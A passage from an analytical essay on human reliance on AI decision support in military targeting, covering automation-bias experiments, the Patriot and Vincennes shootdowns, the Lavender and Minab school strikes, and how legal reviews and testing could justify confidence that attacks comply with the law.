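The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and practice scores. Its percentages are about twice as high as those in the second row, mainly because the regression includes only the 870 trials with wrong advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. By both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

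Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice. The published counts don't establish this, because they seem to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The total was 516, which is too close for the researchers to have left out the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected right advice. The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, so this probably describes most of the 229 cases counted as rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

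Calling these cases aversion is also a problem because the advice was right only about half the time. With only two possible answers, it was no more useful than a coin toss. Participants didn't know this, but ignoring the AI completely would have been the right level of reliance.

The finding about wrong advice is stronger, though it comes from a narrow test. Cadets are not experienced officers, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey. Matching a wing shape to a guide is much simpler than judging a target file. The public sample came from nine countries and dates from 2022, before most people had used a language model. Participants in that sample scored only 52% during practice, so many had good reason to doubt their own answers. The gap remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants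 who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

Even so, the result challenges Horowitz and Kahn's assumption in the earlier study that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from the public.

### Two misidentified aircraft

Two accidents show what these errors can look like in combat. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, one of two allied aircraft that Patriots destroyed during the invasion of Iraq. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The table draws on the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) and the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

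| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the main system showed | A missile of the kind that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery | An aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code |
| What the crew believed | A missile was attacking them | An Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Less than four minutes after the captain learned of the aircraft |
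| Deaths | 2 | About 290 |

The Patriot computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered radar-homing missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it descended towards its base. The Patriot crew also sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" challenge, but a fault that the pilots didn't know about kept it from replying. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited view of other air traffic. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

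This was an error of commission, but it is less clear that the crew trusted the machine too much. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the one check they could make seemed to confirm what it showed. They also followed their rules of engagement. The other shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, may have been different. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary of the investigation did not explain how.

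The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes could not identify types of aircraft. It tracked the airliner's height, speed and transponder code, and the crew had to work out what it was. The civilian code did not settle the question because military aircraft could send one too. Kahn and colleagues present the incident as a case of people relying on a machine too little, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, but the official inquiry does not support that account.

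The crew's first mistake came partly from trusting a machine. A separate display briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The display kept picking up signals from the area around the airport after the airliner had flown away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

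After that, the crew neglected better data. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable. The captain, who was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, relied on that officer. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

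Investigators thought that stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members convinced that they faced an F-14 unconsciously made the evidence fit, might explain the false reports. This is closer to the confirmation bias behind the 2021 Kabul strike than to algorithm aversion, because the crew believed one machine reading and overlooked others.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the error probably did not settle the decision, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Gen. George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

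Telling the Patriot crew to trust their system less might have saved the Tornado, and the opposite instruction to the Vincennes crew might have saved the airliner. But neither crew could have known beforehand which instruction they needed. A quick way to check the particular aircraft would have helped both crews more.

### What changes how much people rely on a machine

People watch a machine less closely when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An armed force still has reason to prefer more accurate software, because fewer mistakes can get through even when the reviewer is less alert. Suppose one program is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving 50. A better program is wrong in only ten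 cases, and its more relaxed reviewer catches one, leaving nine. The reviewer's inattention becomes more dangerous when conditions change. If the enemy adopts new camouflage and the better program starts getting 100 cases wrong, a reviewer who still catches only one error in ten will miss 90.

People also respond to claims about a system's record. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. For AI advice, this description mattered much more to people who already trusted AI than to those who didn't. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, and it was reasonable given what the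 cadets knew. But the advisers described as tested in the experiment were no more accurate than the others, so the label increased reliance without giving people a better reason to rely on the advice. An officer would learn more from a statement of where and against what a system had been tested than from the word "tested".

**The interface** affects how easily people can check an output. On the Vincennes, the large screens shared by the captain and his senior officers could not show an aircraft's current altitude, so they had to look at a smaller console or ask someone. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on those screens and studying how to make the friend-or-foe display follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested marking aircraft as ascending or descending. These changes would have made the contradictory evidence easier to see without requiring anyone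 to trust Aegis more.

Patriot displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A missile icon is quick to read, but by itself it doesn't show how broad the criteria for classifying an object as a missile are, or how closely the object fits them. A short note that a descending jet could also meet the criteria might have given the crew a reason to wait.

Explanations can help, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs get people to question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the warehouse example, the software might display a message that it flagged the building because trucks leave it the night before each drone launch. That sounds convincing,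 but it adds nothing if the analyst already knew about the trucks. It would be more useful to prompt the analyst to find out what the trucks carry.

Training can lead crews to rely on the machine too much or too little. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. After the Vincennes accident, Fogarty recommended missile exercises in which some target drones would imitate airliners' codes and flight paths. If every target in an exercise is hostile, a crew can get a perfect score by always firing. Mixing simulated airliners with simulated attacks penalises crews who fire at everything as well as those who are too reluctant to fire.

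**Orders and procedures** can lead people to follow a machine by default even when nobody trusts it much. Kahn and colleagues note that if a procedure requires staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, not from the operator's bias. The Patriot rules of engagement allowed crews to fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for a radar-homing missile. British investigators concluded that these rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

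The crew of the Vincennes initially labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", and Crowe wrote that the captain would have had to treat it as a possible threat even if nobody had called it an F-14. The crew therefore needed evidence to stop treating the aircraft as hostile, whereas Article 50(1) presumes civilian status.

Telling reviewers to follow the machine unless they can name a relevant fact it lacked also makes agreement the default. That instruction would have done little to help the Patriot crew, who had a minute and no direct link to their headquarters.

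### Is this a problem of training or organisation?

Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue". The West Point cadets in their study had more military and AI education than the public and were better at resisting wrong advice. But the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point also selects its students, and they may have taken a military exercise more seriously than paid or volunteer survey respondents. Once the regression accounted for whether someone was a cadet, their background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. So it is unclear whether an AI course would have the same benefit elsewhere.

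The accidents give more support to an organisational explanation. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only one mentions crew training, which it groups with firing doctrine. Others include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and flight route planning. Better training might have made the crew doubt the missile symbol, but it could not have supplied the codes or the communications equipment.

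The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot also found that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The Board called the deficiency behind the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Operators cannot be expected to make up for a known fault that the organisation has left in place.

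The Vincennes evidence is more mixed. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and put an inexperienced officer in his usual post. Crist thought this removed a second check on the operators' reports. Fogarty added that the senior officer's radio duties made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. Those were organisational choices. But the senior officer still had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, and better training might have led him to look at it.

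Training can teach people to use a check, but the organisation decides whether they have one, what the training covers and what happens if they do nothing. The organisational explanation is therefore more convincing for these accidents, although neither inquiry can show how much each factor contributed. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the effect of procedures through team experiments. Researchers could give teams with the same prior training the same mixture of right and wrong advice, ordering one group to fire unless they found a reason not to and the other to hold fire until a second source confirmed the threat. Giving half of each group an AI course would show whether the course or the order made more difference.

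## Human review under time pressure in Gaza and Iran

An organisation that requires human approval also limits how long each review can take through its staffing and deadlines. Some of the shortest recorded reviews took place in Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly checked people whom the Lavender system had marked as potential targets.

### Twenty seconds per person

Yuval Abraham's 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system had correctly identified whether someone was linked to Hamas about 90% of the time. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target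 was a man, because the militant groups' military wings had no women.

Checking a target's sex could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman on the list. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. If 300 of those were women, a perfect check would remove them and leave 3,400 men. More time spent checking sex would not have helped, because the officer needed different evidence, such as whether a militant's old phone now belonged to his brother. Even a correct listing showed only a link to Hamas, which ran ministries and a police force as well as fighting units.

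Lack of time doesn't fully explain such short checks. One officer reported handling dozens of targets a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. At ten minutes each, 100 officers could have checked all 37,000 names in about eight working days. The officers presumably had other duties, and ten minutes may still be too little to judge whether someone is a fighter. But given these figures, commanders seem to have wanted little more from the check than 20 seconds could provide.

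The Israeli military rejects this account. It has denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and cites its rule that analysts must verify each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, since some units may ignore this rule under pressure. The six anonymous officers can describe what they saw, but not how common it was across the army. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the dispute.

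### How a school stayed on a target list

The better documented case is a US strike in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. After the first explosion, teachers took children from the playground into a prayer room. The second missile struck within minutes and part of the roof collapsed, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth 'set the stage' for killing 123 kids* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

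Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The apparent target was an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school building had once belonged to the base, so the label "military" was once correct. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play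 area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the government's auditor had criticised long-standing deficiencies.

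People reportedly reviewed the site again after 2019 without correcting the record. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Decoder also reports several reviews and says the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above. In that case, the age of the imagery would not explain the error by itself, and somebody either misread the image or renewed the label without looking closely at it. Other accounts say the underlying record was more than ten years old, which could also be true if the label was older than the picture.

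### The checks before the strike

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. Analysts tried to update thousands of records before the assault began. They started with moving targets and sites that immediately threatened US forces, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of CNN's reporting in July. Fixed sites had lower priority, and the analysts never reached the base in Minab.

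The database displayed warnings that such records were out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026). A senior officer had to approve each target before it was added to the strike list. But an officer who approves a target despite such a warning has not confirmed that the target is still military, and has only accepted the risk that it is not.

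This could happen without anyone being indifferent to schools. If 800 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, a commander who obeyed every warning would have 200 targets left for the opening day, and could not tell from the warnings which of the 800 had become a school. The commander could delay the attack, find more analysts or override the warnings, but only overriding them would keep the attack on schedule. The number of targets that actually carried warnings is not public.

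The military can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the region, reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

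Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. They map the civilians near a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. None reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had left them out of the planning and partly because there were so few of them. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites CENTCOM's commander, Adm. Brad Cooper, as saying that the command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. An unreleased Pentagon report records a staff cut from 40 to nine at the department's specialist centre during 2025. Bloomberg cautioned that it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school. It seems quite likely that a competent review would have, since the playground markings were visible from space, but one person could not have reviewed 1,000 sites.

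The last possible check was Palantir's Maven system, which staff used to do in minutes targeting work that had previously taken hours. Some at CENTCOM reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. These details come from Bloomberg, as cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter. The headline goes further than the text, which lists AI as one of several causes.

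Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because customers may not have requested the check.

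Wrongly believing that a check exists can be worse than knowing there is none, because people may stop doing the work themselves. Staff may have made an error of omission here, taking the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that it had checked for old data and found none. Better software might not have saved the school, because if commanders overrode one automated warning to keep to the schedule, they could also have overridden one from Maven.

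No one seems to have been able to notice the mistake at the last moment, either. Unlike the drone in the warehouse example, a Tomahawk has no pilot watching the target, and the attack came on a school day.

### What is official

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake | Unnamed officials describing preliminary findings; the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
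| An analyst recorded the change of use in 2019 | Unnamed sources; Kaine repeats it from press reports |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources, reported by CNN |
| CENTCOM's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one | Adm. Cooper |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Unnamed sources, reported by Bloomberg |
| Finding flaws in the intelligence was not Palantir's responsibility | Palantir |

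A general from outside CENTCOM investigated the strike and submitted findings in April, which CENTCOM then kept. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that the military also never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disagreed, saying that the outside inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

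In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since then. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July, he told Fox News that "it is possible" old intelligence or a US mistake was the cause, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

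### How much time could reviewers have had?

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If people review targets without a break, the average time for each is:

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours worked by each / number of targets

| Arrangement for 1,000 targets | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One target after another for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, all working 24 hours | 29 minutes |
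| 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours | 14 minutes |
| The same 20 on 12-hour shifts, with two people checking each target | 7 minutes |

The figure of twenty reviewers is invented, because CENTCOM has not announced how many people checked targets that day. Twenty-nine minutes might be enough to confirm that a known radar is still standing, but it would be very little time to assemble a file on an unfamiliar building and weigh the harm to its neighbours.

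The calculation is only a rough guide because the average understates the total scrutiny that many targets received. Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists" of targets, so staff were not starting from nothing that morning and may have spent days on some targets in earlier years. Targets also come in groups. If a base contains 15 of them, one analyst can study its surroundings once for all 15.

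Earlier work helps only if it is still correct, however, so someone has to check a fixed site again before the attack. Suppose a first look at a recent image takes ten minutes. Checking 1,000 targets would then take about 167 hours, or 14 people working one 12-hour shift, and checking 5,000 would take about 70 people. The ten minutes is a guess, and properly revalidating a target takes much longer. But a quick look might have been enough in Minab, and the New York Times reports that intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military's regional commands. The hard part may have been knowing early enough which of the thousands of possible targets would be on the first day's list.

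This matters legally because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything *feasible* to verify a target. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to act because the jet appeared to be a missile. In Minab, the United States chose the day and the number of targets. An attacker can hardly call verification infeasible only because it scheduled too many strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the US failed to take all feasible precautions and that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Whether anyone committed a war crime is a separate question that depends on whether they acted deliberately or recklessly. Proof that a particular commander knew about the warnings and dismissed them would be important evidence of recklessness.

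Speed also increases the number of mistakes, even if each review is as good as before. If 1% of target records are wrong, a force makes one mistake on the first day if it attacks 100 targets, and ten if it attacks 1,000. The faster force also has less chance to learn from a mistake before it attacks more targets. One of CNN's sources said that US officials knew within days how the Minab mistake had happened. But by then, based on figures that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, US forces may have attacked about 5,000 targets, some perhaps chosen from equally old records.

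### Did AI remove the checks, or did the Pentagon?

Woodcock and Dorsey's reading of Minab centres on the speed that AI made possible. They accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that software turned it into attacks at unprecedented speed and scale, and removed pauses in which someone might have questioned it. They call such pauses "friction" and think that armed forces wrongly treat them as waste. They also worry that if 1,000 strikes a day becomes normal, a commander who skips a check may seem to meet the legal standard of a reasonable commander.

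heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a similar analysis, which blames old data and a highly accelerated, software-supported process, not a language model. Witnesses made a related point to Congress on 16 September, when they warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports. The hearing was apparently the one listed in Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was poorly placed to establish what had gone wrong in Minab.

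One of those witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him and reports that US forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month without a conclusive result. That outcome weakens the case for accepting worse reviews to win quickly, though it doesn't show that the reviews were poor.

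The other reading is that the institution is to blame, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). US forces made terrible mistakes in Kunduz and Kabul, and experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon responded with a plan in 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but under Hegseth it abandoned the policies and eliminated most of the posts. Crootof argues that attention to AI gives the people who made those cuts an excuse.

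The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, supports Crootof's argument. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, who then led the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, gave a similar explanation after the Minab strike. He said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

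Officials have given different accounts of AI's role. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to human error. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had helped to "set the stage", along with the rushed schedule, gaps in the intelligence and the staff cuts. Both accounts may be true, because even when software did not mislabel a school, relying on it can lead people to skip the work that would have exposed the error.

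Most of the known failures support the institutional explanation. The 2019 note had no effect because two databases were not connected. Hegseth's department cut the civilian-harm staff, and commanders bypassed the warnings. These failures could all have happened without AI. The evidence that AI removed a check is weaker, and consists mainly of reports that Maven reduced hours of work to minutes and that some staff expected it to find outdated data.

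But the software's speed may have been decisive in one respect. Before Maven, targeting was a tenth as fast by Just Security's account, and at that rate US forces would have struck about 100 targets on the first day. If the base in Minab had too low a priority for analysts to recheck, it might not have been among those 100, and analysts would have had more time to discover the school. But the New York Times describes the Revolutionary Guards' navy as a top target, so even a much slower campaign might have begun with the same strike. The planners' ranking of the first day's targets would help show which possibility is right, but the Pentagon has not published it.

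## What would justify confidence that attacks comply with the law

The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike felt confident in a check that did not exist.

*Compliance* means that an attack meets the legal rules. *Confidence* is someone's belief that it does, and that confidence is *justified* when it matches the evidence of how the people and machines perform in the conditions of use.

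A commander who approves the warehouse strike without asking what the trucks carry breaks Article 57 by skipping a feasible check, even if the bomb destroys a store of drones. The outcome of one strike is therefore weak evidence of compliance. A force needs evidence from many cases, including how its staff handled them.

### Who needs confidence, and what they can inspect

| Who | What they can usually inspect | What they often cannot |
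|---|---|---|
| The commander | The target file and the people who prepared it | Test data, and how the software weighed its sources |
| The state | Test results, logs and classified investigations | What a reviewer was thinking, or what is inside a building in enemy territory |
| Allies | Whatever their partner shares | The partner's legal reviews and logs |
| Civilians | The damage and public reports | Why the attack happened and whether software contributed |

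West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, says commanders should know how many people and objects in the area have a doubtful status, and how well the system tells civilians from combatants. They should also know how often someone updates its data, how it weighs old information against new, and whether it tends to spare ambiguous targets. A commander can't learn most of this from a screen, so the state has to pass on its test results.

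Allies have political as well as legal reasons to care whether a partner's strikes comply with the law. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether "we could" strike lawfully and a policy adviser considers whether "we should". Even a lawful strike can split a coalition. An ally that sees only its partner's conclusion that a strike was lawful has to take that conclusion on trust before it can consider whether the strike should have gone ahead.

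Civilians can usually inspect the least evidence about an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes what happened to Barakat, a Syrian farm worker, in 2019. Two friends were driving him home while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, about 300 metres away. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's own observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, although the detection did not establish who was in the vehicle. Barakat lost his right arm and both friends died.

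The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the operation became public only in 2026. The number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without it. Article 36, the British non-profit, wants states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. A force has some reason to keep detailed test results secret, since an enemy could use them to choose its camouflage, but that hardly justifies hiding for seven years whether software helped to select a vehicle.

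### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". During the drafting, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The idea did not win wide support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

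Many states apparently don't review the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to conduct reviews below 20, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, but outsiders also can't judge how rigorous the reviews are. The United States and Israel review weapons without having joined the Protocol. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

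The Protocol does not define "means" of warfare, so whether the term covers decision-support systems is open to argument. Buchan uses it for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Under that definition, states must review Lavender and Gospel because they inform targeting, even if people make the final decisions. States would not have to review software that only maps terrain. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* supports a similarly broad reading. The United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so it could leave Maven unreviewed unless government lawyers treat it as part of a weapon.

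Buchan's test seems right, because software that nominates targets can affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance system does. Under this test, Poland would need to review Maven itself, because a state that acquires a system cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or of another state.

Even a rigorous review of a system would not show that attacks using it comply with the law. Reviewers assess the system's normal or expected use, whereas distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances of each attack. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a review, because the problem is mainly how a force uses them. Reviewers can attach conditions to their approval. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but poorly otherwise. Reviewers could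 warn commanders of these limits. But if they approved Lavender on the assumption that officers would spend ten minutes on each name, their approval would give little assurance that attacks were lawful when officers spent 20 seconds.

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Assaad and Dorsey think software that changes after deployment may need continuous or repeated review. Under either view, replacing the language model that ranks targets in Maven would probably count as a material change. The disagreement matters more for a system that keeps learning, since many small changes can add up to a large one without anyone noticing. Repeated review is safer for such systems, but a force whose software stays fixed could reasonably wait for a material change.

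### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a force wants to show that its process wrongly approves an attack on a civilian object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a process with that true error rate would make no errors in 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time.

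Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets that US and Israeli forces struck in Iran over 40 days. The table applies each upper bound to a campaign of that size.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors at that rate over 17,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 170 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
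| 51,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 |

The last column gives the highest number of errors that the trials don't rule out, not the expected number. A process with 3,000 error-free trials might have an error rate far below 1 in 1,000, but the trials alone can't establish that. A single error in 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 630, and the force would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

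The calculation also depends on the trials being independent and representative. If a developer tests ten photographs of each of 300 buildings, and the software tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 results provide little more evidence than 300 would. If every test record is up to date, even a large number of trials without errors will provide no evidence about mistakes like the one in Minab.

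Rare but important cases need their own trials. If 30 of the 3,000 test buildings are schools and the system makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for schools is still about 10%.

Repeated testing can also give a force false confidence. If 20 companies each submit software with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, on average one of them will complete 3,000 trials without an error by chance. And if a developer corrects an error, the corrected version needs testing on fresh cases, because passing the old ones shows only that the software handles cases its developer has seen.

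Buchan has a different worry about opaque software, that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Luck is unlikely to produce thousands of independent, representative successes. A technical explanation matters more when the force wants to use the software somewhere the trials did not cover, because it can help predict whether the software will work there too.

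### Testing the team and not just the machine

Trials of software alone measure only its proposals, which people then accept, reject or change. Suppose software wrongly proposes a civilian object in 1 of every 100 cases. If careful reviewers reject 90% of those mistakes, 1 case in 1,000 ends in a wrongful attack. If hurried reviewers reject only half, the figure is 1 in 200. Over 17,000 cases, the same software with the same test results would lead to 17 wrongful attacks with careful reviewers and 85 with hurried ones.

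The team can also make mistakes when the software makes none. A commander might override a correct warning, or an analyst might enter the wrong coordinates. The ICRC therefore recommends tests that consider how people are likely to use a system, including their tendency to rely on it too much. It also recommends that tests include realistic civilian activity and enemy deception.

Just Security compares testing rules that several US senators proposed in May and June 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of human operators doing similar work. That standard is a useful minimum for a machine that acts alone, but it would not show how well people perform with decision support. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment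 of how people and machines interact. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton comes closest to measuring how people and machines perform together, because it would require the Pentagon to find out when AI improves human performance and when AI worsens it.

Team trials are feasible but take a lot of staff time. If five people spend half an hour on each of 3,000 case files, the trials take 7,500 hours, or about four years of work for one person. A large armed force could manage that, though perhaps not after every software update. The trials would need to include many different teams, because even 3,000 good results from one excellent team would be weak evidence of how other teams perform.

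Making the trials realistic is harder. Staff who know they are being tested may look for mistakes more carefully than they would in the twelfth hour of a shift. A force could reduce this problem by mixing test files into ordinary work, provided nobody could act on them by accident. It would also have to reproduce the deadlines of a real campaign, because trials that allow half an hour per file do not justify confidence in a team that will have two minutes.

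### Judgements with no answer key

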